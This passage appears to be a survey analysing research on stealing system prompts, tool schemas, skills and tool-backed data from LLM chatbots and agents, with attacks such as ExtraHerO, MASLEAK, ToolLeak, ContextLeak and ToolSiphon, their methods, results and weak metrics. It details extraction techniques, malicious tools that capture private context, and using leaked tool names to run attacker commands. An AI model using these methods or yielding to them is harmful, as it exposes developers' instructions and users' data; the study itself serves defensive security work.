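The first study used 150 system prompts, ranging from about 100 tokens at level 1 to 4,000 or more at level 5. All five similarity scores declined gradually from level 1 to level 5. But higher levels also have more structure, level 4 has defences, and humans wrote the level 5 prompts, so length may not explain the whole decline. The length test in output2prompt isolates the effect of length better because it used only one kind of prompt. In that test, longer prompts reduced accuracy in wording and detail much more than in general meaning.

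The second study was the filter test described earlier, in which the scores fell once the attacker saw only the final answer. An attacker can still ask the application to include its prompt in that answer, but the filter removes the evidence that the application reveals while working, such as the name of a tool it has just called. A short answer can also reveal only a limited amount about a long prompt, and a later section works out that limit.

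### How ExtraHerO works

Li and colleagues designed their attack, ExtraHerO, for these conditions. It starts from the generic template mentioned earlier, which has blanks for a role, a task, an input format, a workflow, an output format, tools and constraints. For each tool, the template also has blanks for its name, parameters, purpose and when to use it. An attacker who knows nothing about our legal assistant can still assume it has a role and probably some tools, and can ask about each.

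ExtraHerO first fills in the template roughly, then divides the draft into parts and works on one at a time, with a limited number of queries for each. Once it has found that the assistant searches court decisions, it can include this in its queries about the search tool. Li and colleagues argue that a model is more likely to continue a description that already matches its instructions. Finally, ExtraHerO combines the parts into one prompt.

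Within each part, an LLM acting as the prober writes a question with one of a few aims: to find components, count them, get details, learn how something is used, trace a process or start in a new direction. An LLM acting as the analyst reads the reply, updates the draft and writes a text gradient saying what is still missing, which the prober uses for its next question. ExtraHerO uses this feedback to get new outputs, whereas T-GPS uses feedback to improve its guess about an output it already has. ExtraHerO therefore combines inversion with direct questioning. Because its questions are about the system prompt, a filter is more likely to catch them than output2prompt's queries.

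The third role, the evaluator, decides when to stop. It measures the information gain of each round as the share of new tokens in the draft:

IGᵢ = |Tᵢ \ Tᵢ₋₁| / |Tᵢ₋₁|

Tᵢ is the set of different tokens in the draft after round i, and the numerator counts those that were absent one round earlier. If a draft with 200 different tokens gains 20 new ones, the information gain is 20/200, or 0.10. The evaluator also computes the cosine similarity between successive pieces of feedback, and it uses both numbers from the last few rounds. The best thresholds in the tests were 0.15 for gain and 0.90 for similarity.

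| Information gain | Feedback from round to round | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15 in every recent round | Similarity always at least 0.90 | Stop |
| At least 0.15 in some recent round | Similarity always at least 0.90 | Restart in a new direction |
| Any | Similarity below 0.90 at some point | Continue |

The reason for restarting is that a draft shouldn't keep growing while the analyst keeps complaining about the same gap. If it does, the model is probably making things up. (The table follows the published formulas. The accompanying explanation of the stopping rule has similarity falling below its threshold, which contradicts them.)

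Information gain is a crude measure of progress. Li and colleagues treat each new token as a successful leak, but changing "court decisions" to "judicial rulings" also adds tokens, and so does an invented rule. They present the stopping rule as a way to save queries but don't report how many queries ExtraHerO uses, so readers can't tell whether ExtraHerO beats the other attacks on an equal query budget.

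### Why word overlap misleads

Li and colleagues argue that the usual scores can reward the wrong text. In their example, the original instruction tells an agent to access the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise scheduled events. Text A keeps almost every word but tells the agent to refuse to do each of these things. Text B, which is laid out with tags, gives the right instruction in different words, such as "future appointments" and "short overview".

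| | Text A (opposite meaning) | Text B (faithful paraphrase) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 59 | 3 |
| ROUGE-L | 84 | 27 |
| METEOR | 94 | 25 |
| BERTScore | 97 | 87 |

Text A's ROUGE-L score is 0.84 if "user's" counts as two words. The original then has 22 words and text A has 28. They share 21 in the same order, every word of the original except "should", so the score is 2 × 21 / (22 + 28). Adding "refuse to" three times lowers the score only slightly because ROUGE-L treats those words like any others. BERTScore compares embeddings of individual tokens instead of exact words, but it ranks the two texts the same way.

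Li and colleagues therefore give more weight to two other scores. The first is the embedding similarity of the whole prompts. The second, structural keyword matching, is the percentage of the original prompt's important terms that the recovered prompt contains. An LLM lists these terms, such as the prompt's role, domain concepts, and function and parameter names.

They don't report either score for the calendar example, and keyword matching might well score it wrongly. Text A contains "calendar", "upcoming meetings" and "scheduled events", so it could get full marks while reversing the instruction, and text B could lose marks for writing "appointments". Keyword matching also doesn't penalize invented content. ExtraHerO scored 100 on a prompt for a warehouse inventory bot. It recovered the three functions, the order in which to call them and the rule to check demand when stock falls below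 10 units, but it also added duties concerning supplier reliability, quality control and regulatory compliance that the original doesn't contain. The 10-unit threshold is strong evidence of a real leak, but an attacker without the original couldn't tell which duties were real.

Whole-prompt similarity has the opposite weakness, because vague text on the right subject scores well. Nazir and colleagues stopped reporting embedding similarity for inversion because the scores were nearly always high. *The Prompt Stealing Fallacy* criticizes research on image-generator prompts for relying on similarity of meaning and neglecting style.

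### Results on chatbots

The main test compared ExtraHerO with five other attacks on the same 150 prompts. The naive attack asks for the instructions directly, and RememberTheStart has the model continue from words that often begin system prompts. The table gives means and standard deviations in percent.

| Attack | ROUGE-L | Whole-prompt similarity | Keywords recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 18 ± 29 | 50 ± 34 | 17 ± 29 |
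| output2prompt | 3 ± 4 | 41 ± 9 | 0.3 ± 1.5 |
| T-GPS | 9 ± 7 | 59 ± 24 | 10 ± 15 |
| PRSA | 9 ± 5 | 63 ± 11 | 5 ± 11 |
| RememberTheStart | 20 ± 25 | 61 ± 30 | 20 ± 31 |
| ExtraHerO | 17 ± 12 | 75 ± 10 | 31 ± 30 |

The best attack, ExtraHerO, recovered only about 31% of the keywords on average. Its 11-point lead over RememberTheStart is probably real, since averaging over 150 prompts reduces the uncertainty in each mean to about 2.5 points. But the standard deviation is as large as the mean, so the average is a poor predictor of the result for any one application. ExtraHerO recovered every keyword for some prompts, including the inventory bot's, and must have recovered very few for many others.

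PRSA scored 63 for similarity even though its text had only 5% of the keywords, which suggests that vague text can score high. ExtraHerO did better, at 75, but zero is not a useful baseline for these scores.

The comparison with PRSA and T-GPS may also be unfair. Li and colleagues say they ran both on the chatbot's general introduction of itself. In the inventory example, however, the recovered prompts describe lists of capabilities and comparisons with ChatGPT, the kind of answers output2prompt's questions produce. Both attacks seem to have reconstructed the attacker's questions instead of the developer's instructions. Inversion does have this weakness, but different questions might have given better results.

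All the attacks targeted GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Newer models may disclose more or less. GPT-4o also wrote the prompts in the first four levels, so its descriptions of them may resemble the originals more closely than if a human had written the prompts.

Li and colleagues then tested ExtraHerO with parts removed. Adding the feedback loop to a naive attack raised whole-prompt similarity from 29 to 75 and keyword recovery from 1% to 17%. Adding the stages as well lowered keyword recovery to 14%, and adding the stopping and restart rules raised it to 21%. Most of the benefit therefore came from feedback, even though the method is named after its staged approach. The results vary enough that differences of a few points could easily be noise.

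The full attack's keyword recovery is 21% here but 31% in the main table. It is 50% without a defence in a third test, which measures the effect of telling the model not to reveal its instructions. Li and colleagues don't explain these differences, so the 31% is best treated as approximate. The defence cut keyword recovery from 50% to 15%, level with RememberTheStart, but whole-prompt similarity fell only from 81 to 73. ExtraHerO could still describe the application in general terms but had lost most of the specifics.

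Li and colleagues compared behaviour using ten general questions, such as how the application would approach a task. Answers from ExtraHerO's prompts were only 2.3 points closer to the original's than those of the next-best attack. Answers to general questions don't depend much on function names or stock thresholds, so this test is weak evidence of whether a clone would do the job.

A later attack also succeeded more often when it included a recovered prompt. Its success rate was 13% without one, 77% with ExtraHerO's prompt, and 41% with output2prompt's, which contained almost none of the keywords. The researchers also changed the attack's wording when they added the recovered prompt, so the stolen information may explain only part of the increase.

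### Results on agents that operate a screen

The last experiments used six agents, all running on GPT-4o, that operate a phone, browser or computer by looking at the screen and then clicking or typing. The attacker controlled a web page that displayed questions as visible text. The agent typed its replies into a box on the page, where the attacker could read them.

| Agent | Platform | Keywords, ExtraHerO | Keywords, best other attack | Similarity, ExtraHerO | Similarity, best other attack |
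|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileAgent | Phone | 77% | 0% | 82 | 74 |
| AppAgent | Phone | 33% | 7% | 83 | 65 |
| BrowserUse | Web | 27% | 27% | 86 | 72 |
| SeeAct | Web | 4% | 0% | 78 | 68 |
| Agent-S | Computer | 35% | 9% | 87 | 64 |
| UFO | Computer | 17% | 3% | 79 | 73 |

The average for ExtraHerO is 32%, almost the same as for chatbots, but without MobileAgent it would be 23%. Each row is one system prompt, and the keyword lists may be short. For example, an attacker who recovered 10 of 13 keywords would score 77%, and one who recovered 1 of 25 would score 4%. Li and colleagues attribute the low score on SeeAct to its very wordy tool descriptions.

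The prompt recovered for AppAgent scored only 33%, but it had the right names for the functions that tap, type, long-press and swipe, along with their parameters and the three allowed swipe distances. An attacker would find these details useful. Output2prompt's version described an application that helps users with a variety of tasks and has a friendly interface.

The experiment is a weaker test of hidden outputs than it appears, because these agents could type whole paragraphs for the attacker to read. An agent that only clicks buttons reveals very little. Li and colleagues also restarted the session whenever an agent refused, although their stated rule is that an attack fails if the agent detects it and refuses. A service that suspends suspicious users would be harder to attack.

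On web tasks, the copies' written responses were fairly similar to the original's whichever attack had supplied the prompt, but only ExtraHerO's prompts reproduced a substantial share of the original's actions, with an average lead of 34 points. To repeat an agent's actions, a copy needs the names of the functions the agent can call, which a general description of the product doesn't include.

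## Recovering tool names, descriptions and skills

A paraphrased system prompt can still work, but a paraphrased tool schema is more likely to fail because ordinary code processes the model's calls. A call to `case_search` fails if the tool's name is `legal_case_search`, and a call that supplies `limit` may fail if the parameter is `top_k`.

An attacker also needs to know a tool's exact name for some later attacks. One is name collision, described in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which a malicious tool has almost the same name as a legitimate one, so that the model picks the malicious one.

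Tool text is in some ways an easier target than a system prompt, because parts of it may be public and it affects behaviour that any user can see. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) assumes, without testing it, that an attacker can often work out a tool's fields from documentation or from watching the application.

An attacker can recover tool text at three levels of detail.

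| Level | For the case-search tool |
|---|---|
| Capability list | The assistant can search court decisions |
| Paraphrased description | It has a case-search tool that takes a question and returns up to 20 published decisions |
| Exact schema | `legal_case_search`, with the parameters `query` and `top_k` and the developer's own description |

Attackers can often get a list of an app's capabilities, since the store listing contains much of it. There is some evidence that they can also get paraphrased descriptions and exact names. For example, ExtraHerO recovered AppAgent's function names and parameters. But few studies measure schema recovery. Most studies score the hidden prompt as a whole or count tool names, and none of those discussed below compares recovered schemas with the originals field by field.

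### Asking for an inventory

The simplest method is to ask the application which tools it has. Willison got his list of 23 named tools from Claude this way. But a model can list only what it has received. *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that newer versions of the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code give the model tool names without their full descriptions. If asked for a schema it hasn't loaded, such an agent can only guess.

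Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how well asking works in a difficult setting. In a multi-agent system, several agents with their own prompts and tools pass work to one another. The attacker writes to the first agent, sees only what the last one produces, and knows only the system's general purpose. The chance of getting an agent's details is therefore a product of three probabilities:

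P(extract) = P(request reaches the agent) × P(agent discloses) × P(details survive to the final answer)

If each of the three probabilities is 0.9, the attack works 73% of the time. The MASLEAK attack has each agent fill in a form with its details and pass on both the form and the request. The form includes an invented example, which a model writes to suit the product, using its public descriptions. Without the form, every score fell below 0.35. That test seems to have removed the example along with the form, so it doesn't show how much the public descriptions contributed.

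The researchers built 810 systems for software, finance and medical tasks, each with three to six agents, and chose the tools from a pool of 21.

| Model | Similarity of system prompts | System prompts recovered whole | Tools identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.73 | 57% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 72% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.78 | 60% | 71% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.72 | 52% | 44% |

On three of the four models, MASLEAK identified tools less often than it recovered whole system prompts, although the test for tools was much easier. The test matched each name an agent gave to the most similar tool in the pool of 21, so an agent that called its tool "court finder" could still produce a correct answer. An attacker targeting a live product has no such pool. These figures are evidence that asking can reveal which kinds of tools a system has, but they don't show that it can recover a schema.

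Agents also listed tools they didn't have. MASLEAK therefore repeats the request several times, with different examples in the form, and keeps what the answers have in common. When the researchers counted only successful attempts, tool accuracy was at least 93% on every model. This figure is high partly because it excludes failed attempts, which they describe as those that retrieve no relevant information.

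They also ran ten public applications built with the CrewAI framework on their own machines and attacked them. They identified 54% of the tools on average, but the results varied widely. For a recruitment application, they recovered every system prompt word for word but none of the tools. They identified an average of 59% of the tools in ten applications they had commissioned for the Coze platform. One Coze application's scores are identical on every measure to those of an unrelated CrewAI application, which looks like a copying error, so the Coze figures warrant some caution.

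### Inferring tools from behaviour

An attacker who can't get a list can vary ordinary requests and watch how the application handles them. Here is how that might go with our legal assistant.

| Request | Result | What it suggests | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty recent tax cases | Twenty cases | The search tool has a cap of 20 | The system prompt limits the length of answers |
| An unpublished decision that the attacker already has | Nothing found | The tool leaves out unpublished decisions | The database happens to lack this one |
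| The wording of a tax law, then how courts apply it | A section of the code, then court decisions | Two tools divide the work | One tool searches both collections |

Repeating each request with different details would rule out some of the alternatives. If ten unpublished decisions are all missing, the gap is probably deliberate. But the attacker still wouldn't know whether the limit comes from the tool description, the system prompt or the code. The attacker also wouldn't learn the tool's name, because a list of 20 cases would look the same whether the tool is called `legal_case_search` or `find_decisions`. This method can produce a paraphrased description, but not an exact schema.

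A paraphrase of a tool's description is enough for some purposes. ToolSiphon, the attack by Zang and colleagues, uses real or invented descriptions to reach the data behind a tool, without ever extracting the developer's text.

Clarifying questions can reveal more about a tool's parameters. If the user asks about a tax rule and the assistant asks whether they mean federal or state law, the statute tool probably has a required jurisdiction parameter with a fixed set of values, though the system prompt might also tell the model to ask. Error messages can even contain exact text. If the application displays a raw error such as "`top_k` must be at most 20", the attacker learns a parameter's name and its limit. A well-built product would replace the error with an apology, and the attacker would learn almost nothing.

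*AgentTrace* (2026) examines how well an observer can use such clues to identify which of several known models runs an agent, rather than to recover its tool schemas. It assumes the observer can see the arguments of each tool call, whether the call succeeded, and the type of any error, such as badly formed data. Errors can also come from the software around the model, which checks the format of calls and retries failed ones, so a parameter limit shown in an error may not be in the text the model receives.

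No one seems to have published a test of how much of a schema an attacker can reconstruct from accepted requests, clarifying questions and errors. An experimenter could easily run one on an agent whose schemas they wrote themselves.

### Adding a tool to the agent

Some agents let users connect their own tools. When the model calls a weather tool that has a city parameter, it fills in the parameter with a city from its context. Xie and colleagues gave coding agents a tool with a free-text parameter for the agent's own instructions, and the models often filled that in too. The researchers think models have learned to refuse such requests in conversation but not while completing a tool call, which would be another case of refusals generalising badly.

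The ToolLeak attack works only if the hidden text is in the model's context when it calls the tool and no filter removes that text from the arguments. The attacker also has to see the arguments, either in the agent's interface or on the server that runs the tool.

This attacker has more access than an ordinary user, because they write part of the text that the model receives and read an output that a chat user wouldn't see. Dong and colleagues also consider an attacker who can define a tool stronger than the one they study. Anyone who installs a coding agent that accepts outside tools has this access to their own copy. The built-in prompt is the same in every copy, so an attacker can extract it from theirs. Customers of our legal assistant can't do this, because the product gives them only a text box.

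Xie and colleagues first tested ToolLeak on simulations of six coding agents, which they built by giving leaked prompts from a public collection to five models. The average embedding similarity between ToolLeak's output and the prompt ranged from 0.89 for the simulated Claude Code to 0.96 for Cline, while no older attack scored above 0.70 on any agent. Embedding similarity measures meaning, and the wording was less accurate than these scores suggest. On an edit-distance measure, where 0 means identical text, ToolLeak scored 0.647 on Claude Code, only slightly better than the best older attack at 0.655.

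The researchers didn't have the original prompts for the real products, so they pooled the sentences extracted across all the attacks and calculated each attack's share of the pool, which they call pseudo-recall. ToolLeak had the highest share in 18 of 25 combinations of agent and model, often 1.00. But pseudo-recall can be high even when an attack recovers little of the prompt. If ToolLeak extracts 20 sentences of a 200-sentence prompt and the other attacks extract none, it scores 1.00 with 10% coverage. In five combinations no attack extracted anything, and four of those used GPT-5.

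None of these scores covers tool schemas separately. The researchers found built-in schemas when they checked the extracted text by hand, but they don't report how many they recovered or how accurately. They also found the name of each agent's command-running tool, which they used in a second attack to make the agent run commands of their choice. This attack often worked on the older versions of the agents, which is indirect evidence that exact tool names leak.

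In *ContextLeak* (2026), Jia, Wang and colleagues study an attacker who publishes a malicious tool and waits for a victim to install it in their agent. The attacker can't send messages to that agent, so the tool's name and description must get the agent to call the tool and put private context into the arguments. That context can be the user's message, the conversation history or the list of installed tools.

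The attacker trains a small model to write the malicious tool's name and description, using 800 simulated users who each have three to five ordinary tools. When the target is the tool list, the reward is zero if the agent ignores the malicious tool. If the agent calls it, the reward is 1 plus the share of the user's tool names that the agent passes to it. For example, the reward is 1.75 if the agent passes three of four names.

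The researchers then tested the resulting tools on different simulated users. The last column of this table shows the average share of names recovered across all users, which is the product of the previous two columns.

| Model running the agent | Agent calls the malicious tool | Tool names recovered when it does | Tool names recovered overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B (used in training) | 86% | 65% | 56% |
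| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 87% | 49% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66% | 92% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85% | 84% | 71% |

These percentages count exact tool names, so they are stronger evidence than MASLEAK's matches. They don't cover descriptions or parameters. Jia and colleagues also report precision (the share of reported tools that the user has) as high as 99% on GPT-4.1. But they search the arguments only for names from their two datasets, so a name that the agent invented would usually not lower the precision.

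Recovery fell as users had more tools, partly because the agent had more alternatives to the malicious tool and partly because a slightly wrong copy of a long name counted as a miss. In a test on Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 20 tools available, the agent called the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases. That test targeted stored memory instead of the tool list, so it is weak evidence of how well tool names would leak from Claude Code.

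### Stealing a skill

An attacker needs only chat access to steal a skill, but the agent has to load the skill before it can disclose all of it. Each skill's name and description are always in the model's context because the model needs them to recognise a relevant task. Asking our legal assistant to list its skills could therefore reveal the name and description of `tax-memo` at any time. To keep the context short, the agent loads the eight-step procedure in SKILL.md only when the model selects the skill.

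In their study of skill stealing, Wang and colleagues tried to extract the whole SKILL.md file but not any scripts or reference documents in the package, because they consider the written procedure the most valuable part. The results therefore don't show how much of a complete package an attacker could get.

They began with ten simple requests written by GPT-5.4 and rewrote each one in 12 ways, which gave 120 requests. Each rewrite combined one of four scenarios with one of three structures. The scenario was educational, hypothetical, a roleplay in which someone has authority to see the text, or absent. The structure was a set of examples in which a model complies, a prompt to reason step by step, or nothing extra. To avoid near-duplicates, they discarded any new request with an embedding similarity above 0.75 to an earlier one and generated another.

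The main test used OpenCode, a coding agent, with five models. The researchers installed the ten most popular skills from skills.sh and targeted the top one, `find-skills`. They sent each request up to three times and scored the best reply, so a success rate of 50% means half the requests worked within three tries.

They scored the replies with exact match, ROUGE-L, embedding similarity and a leakage ratio. For the leakage ratio, GPT-5.4 rated how much of the skill a reply disclosed on a scale from 0 to 1. The next table gives the exact-match rate, then ROUGE-L on a scale of 100, averaged over the five models.

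| Scenario | No added structure | Examples | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% / 80 | 52% / 91 | 72% / 75 |
| Educational | 68% / 71 | 64% / 82 | 54% / 56 |
| Hypothetical | 64% / 76 | 46% / 86 | 58% / 58 |
| Roleplay | 58% / 70 | 50% / 79 | 54% / 56 |

Requests with no scenario or structure obtained the complete file word for word 48% of the time. Their embedding similarity averaged 95 out of 100, and their leakage ratio was 0.91. All 12 combinations had an average leakage ratio of at least 0.76. The evidence so far supports exact recovery of these skills, but not of tool schemas.

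The scenarios didn't help consistently. Each one lowered ROUGE-L compared with the same structure and no scenario. They raised exact match for requests without added structure and mostly lowered it for the others. Each percentage comes from 50 requests, so the margin of error is at least 7 points. The published exact-match averages for four of the combinations also differ by 4 to 14 points between two tables, so the figures above for those four are averages of the per-model results. The difference between 48% and 72% suggests a real effect, but the smaller differences could easily be noise.

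Step-by-step requests had the highest exact-match rate but a fairly low ROUGE-L, because exact match ignores extra text and ROUGE-L penalises it. Kimi K2.5 disclosed the complete file for all ten step-by-step requests without a scenario, but its ROUGE-L was only 72. If the reply contains the whole file, recall is 1, and a score of 0.72 implies a precision of about 0.56. So around 44% of an average reply was other text that an attacker could easily delete, such as the model's reasoning.

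The models differed more than the strategies did. These are the results without a scenario, again with exact match first and ROUGE-L second.

| Model | No added structure | Examples | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% / 99 | 80% / 83 | 80% / 76 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80% / 99 | 60% / 99 | 100% / 72 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 40% / 88 | 70% / 90 | 30% / 80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% / 86 | 40% / 97 | 70% / 82 |
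| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% / 28 | 10% / 85 | 80% / 68 |

DeepSeek V3.2 mostly paraphrased the skill in response to the plainest requests and never gave the exact text. Its embedding similarity was 81 and its leakage ratio was 0.69. Adding examples to the request raised ROUGE-L from 28 to 85, so the model could reproduce much more of the wording than it did without them.

Adding a roleplay to the plainest requests reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's ROUGE-L from 86 to 29 and its leakage ratio from 0.95 to 0.42, while GPT-5's ROUGE-L fell only from 99 to 90. Claude Haiku may be more likely to refuse a request that claims authority than an open one, so an attacker who doesn't know which model runs an application would do well to start with an open request.

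The attack also worked on other platforms. In Claude Code, which the researchers set up to run MiniMax-M2.7 instead of a Claude model, between 0% and 60% of requests produced an exact match, depending on the strategy. In OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, no request produced an exact match, but ROUGE-L ranged from 78 to almost 100. The researchers attribute the lack of exact matches to character-encoding errors in Codex's output, which would matter little to an attacker. They also extracted the skill from the ChatGPT and Claude websites, running GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but present these as individual demonstrations and give no success rates.

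Most strategies extracted the exact text of the `azure-ai` skill, while results for `frontend-design` and `web-design-guidelines` depended heavily on how the attacker structured the request.

All of these skills are public. In the main test, the agents had no instruction to keep them secret, and a model might treat a freely available file as harmless to share. It might even have seen the text in training. A company that sells a private skill would probably add at least an instruction against disclosure, and Wang and colleagues found that even simple defences lowered the exact-match rate. The agents also ran on the researchers' own computers, where a user could open the file directly. A hosted product might give its agent the skill differently, which could make copying easier or harder. The high rates show that these models often reproduce a skill they have loaded, but an outsider may succeed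 less often against a skill that its owner has tried to protect.

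## Attacking with shortened, corrupted or missing documentation

ToolSiphon, an attack that Zang and colleagues introduced in August 2026, starts from a rough description of what one of an agent's tools does and tries to copy the data behind that tool, such as the court decisions behind `legal_case_search`. The researchers also ran the attack with descriptions that they had shortened, corrupted or withheld, so the results are evidence of how much a description helps an attacker. Because ToolSiphon doesn't extract the hidden descriptions, its results don't indicate how easily they leak.

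The attacker sends ordinary questions and sees only the final answers. ToolSiphon doesn't bypass access controls, so it can copy only records the agent is allowed to show the attacker.

### From the question to the database

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document collection with the user's question and the model writes an answer from the results. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), most attacks on such collections combine a phrase that steers the search towards one part of the collection with a command to repeat whatever the search finds. In an agent, the phrase and the command may not reach the collection, because the model picks a tool and then writes the search query itself.

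The first obstacle is the wrong-tool problem described at the start. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models called functions less accurately as the list of tools grew or similar tools were added. Choosing the wrong tool wastes one of the attacker's questions and mixes another tool's records into the copy.

The second obstacle is that the model can drop details when it writes the search. For example, it may reduce a paragraph about Acme's transfer pricing to "tax dispute". *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) lists incorrect argument values among the common errors of models that use tools, but dropping details isn't necessarily an error, since a short search may serve an ordinary user well. It hinders an attacker only because each question has to return new records.

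Rewriting a question can also help an attacker, so it is a problem for them only when it drops details. In *Connect the Dots* (2026), the RAGCrawler attack sent 1,000 questions to each of four RAG systems holding 1,000 documents. When another model first rewrote each question to make it clearer, average coverage rose from 69% to 74%. A document counts as covered once the search retrieves it, even if the answer reveals little of it.

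### Finding phrases that fit only the target

ToolSiphon deals with the wrong-tool problem by building questions from phrases that fit the target tool better than any other. It first collects the related tools, meaning those whose descriptions have a similarity above 0.7 to the target's. It then breaks the descriptions into short functional phrases and scores each phrase c from the target's description:

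m(c) = α(c) − β(c)

Here α(c) is the similarity between the phrase and the target's whole description, and β(c) is the similarity between the phrase and the most similar phrase from any related tool. A phrase scores well if it is typical of the target and unlike any phrase from the related tools. The attack includes the highest-scoring phrases in its questions, using five in most of the tests.

Suppose an attacker wants the court decisions in our legal assistant and knows that another tool looks up statutes. The scores might be as follows, using similarities invented for this example.

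| Phrase c | α(c) | β(c) | m(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "finds court decisions" | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| "search by company" | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| "legal issue" | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| "search by statute" | 0.66 | 0.75 | −0.09 |

"Search by statute" accurately describes the case tool, but a question based on that phrase would probably go to the statute tool. If the attacker keeps the best two phrases and asks about court decisions involving Acme, the question will probably go to the case tool.

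Now suppose the attacker has only two words for each tool, "legal search" for cases and "law lookup" for statutes. The only candidate phrase is "legal search". Its α is 1.00 because the phrase is the whole description, but its β might be 0.90. The best available score would then fall from 0.40 to 0.10. ToolSiphon ranks phrases without setting a minimum score, so it would use "legal search" anyway, and either tool might answer.

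A short phrase can still be distinctive. If the two words were "court decisions", β might be 0.40 and m would be 0.60. The attacker loses most when the words that distinguish the tools are missing, and shortening a description makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

An attacker who can't see the other tools' descriptions can't compute β from them, so ToolSiphon has a model invent shadow tools as stand-ins. For a case-search tool, the model might invent tools for looking up statutes, reviewing contracts and checking court calendars. The invented statute tool would lower the score of "search by statute" much as the real one does. The invented contract tool would match no real tool, and could lower the score of a useful phrase that no real tool shares.

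### Building on earlier answers

ToolSiphon puts names, identifiers and field values from earlier answers into new questions, because a model filling in a search parameter is more likely to keep a specific name than a long description. For example, if an answer about Acme mentions a similar case against Borealis Foods, the next question can ask about Borealis Foods, and that answer may mention other companies.

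The attack copies these details word for word into an ordered list and uses three neighbouring entries at a time. It also tracks what share of the details in each answer is new:

η = number of new details / number of details in the answer

If six of eight details are new, η is 0.75, and the attack continues with that part of the list. If one of ten is new, η is 0.10, and the attack moves to another part.

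Zang and colleagues compared sources of details. Details from earlier answers gave an average coverage of 60%, random names 30%, and names that didn't fit the tool's function 20%. Expanding the genuine details into related ideas also gave only 20%. They think the extra material interfered with the model's choice of search terms, which fits their account of the second obstacle.

After the last question, another model splits the answers into separate records and removes duplicates.

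### With and without the other tools' descriptions

The researchers built agents on Gemini 3 Flash with ten tools each: the target, two related tools and seven unrelated ones. The attacker could ask 200 questions to copy a source of 200 records. The researchers used six datasets, two for each search method. The agents searched patient consultations and financial sentences by meaning, marketing emails and Pokémon data through a database with fuzzy matching, and statutes and documents about gender bias through a keyword search engine.

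A record counted towards coverage only if GPT-5.4 judged that the attacker's version described the same record and kept its core information. Three experts checked 400 of these judgments. The automatic procedure accepted 98.3% of the recoveries that the experts accepted and 2.4% of those they rejected.

The main measure, labelled "reconstruction" in the tables below, is the combined score described earlier, which penalises missing, duplicated and irrelevant records. Each recovered record's quality is the geometric mean of its ROUGE-L score and its similarity of meaning, so a record that scores 0.81 and 1.00 counts as 0.90.

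The first attacker had rough descriptions of the other nine tools, and the second invented five shadow tools.

| Average over six datasets | Other tools' descriptions | Shadow tools |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 74.3% | 66.3% |
| Similarity of wording | 83.2% | 76.7% |
| Similarity of meaning | 90.2% | 85.5% |
| Reconstruction | 76.0% | 69.5% |
| Reconstruction by the best older attack | 34.0% | 30.5% |
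| Questions that reached the target tool | 98.0% | 97.2% |
| Questions that reached only the target tool | 97.7% | 95.8% |

On these agents, the attacker's method mattered far more than whether the other tools' descriptions were real. Reconstruction fell by 6.5 points when those descriptions were invented. An adaptation of IKEA, an older attack that explores a collection through keywords, scored about 40 points lower than ToolSiphon with the same information. It found few new records after the first 50 to 70 questions.

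The last two rows suggest that real descriptions helped the attacker do more than send questions to the right tool. With shadow tools instead of real descriptions, about four more questions out of 200 went partly or wholly elsewhere, but the attacker recovered 16 fewer records. ToolSiphon recovers less than one new record per question at this size, so those four questions should account for only about three of the missing records. Real descriptions may also produce phrases that better match the contents of the source. Part of the difference could be chance, since Zang and colleagues give no margins of error.

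The datasets are all public, so the models may have seen some of the records in training. This can't explain most of the result, because with both remedies removed, the same models averaged only 17% coverage on three of the datasets.

ToolSiphon's success depends on more than the number of questions it asks. With 200 questions, it reached 82% coverage and 84% reconstruction on the health agent, while 200 expert-level medical exam questions reached 41% and 29%. With 1,000 exam questions, coverage rose to 53% but reconstruction fell to 21%, because the answers brought in more text that matched no record.

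### Damaging the descriptions

Real attackers rarely have a clean copy of a tool's description, so Zang and colleagues damaged the attacker's text in four ways. For our case tool, the changes could look like this.

| Version | Attacker's text |
|---|---|
| Original | "Finds court decisions by company, statute or issue. Returns at most 20 cases and leaves out unpublished decisions." |
| One sentence | "Finds court decisions by company, statute or issue." |
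| Short phrase | "Legal search" |
| 30% of words removed | "Finds decisions by company, or issue. Returns 20 cases and leaves unpublished decisions." |
| 30% of words replaced | "Finds garden decisions by company, invoice or issue. Returns at most 20 cases and paints out weekly recipes." |

Removing words can leave the main function readable. Replacing words also adds false phrases, which the attack may then use in its questions.

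The damage affected every description for the attacker with the other tools' descriptions, and the target's description for the attacker with shadow tools, who also uses it as the starting point for inventing the others. The next table gives averages for the health, email and law datasets. The last row is for the version of the attack that uses no phrases from the descriptions and relies only on details from earlier answers. The reconstruction figure in that row averages the published scores of 46%, 27% and 41%.

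| Attacker | Coverage, intact text | Reconstruction, intact text | Coverage, worst damage | Reconstruction, worst damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the other tools' descriptions | 71.7% | 75.3% | 53.0% | 55.3% |
| Invents shadow tools | 65.3% | 68.3% | 52.3% | 56.7% |
| Uses no phrases from descriptions | 56.7% | 38.0% | – | – |

The attack became gradually less effective as the descriptions got worse. With the most damaged descriptions, the first attacker's reconstruction score fell by 20 points and the second's by about 12. The two attackers then scored almost the same, so the other tools' descriptions no longer helped. An attacker with one intact description and five invented ones (68.3%) did clearly better than one with ten badly damaged descriptions (55.3%).

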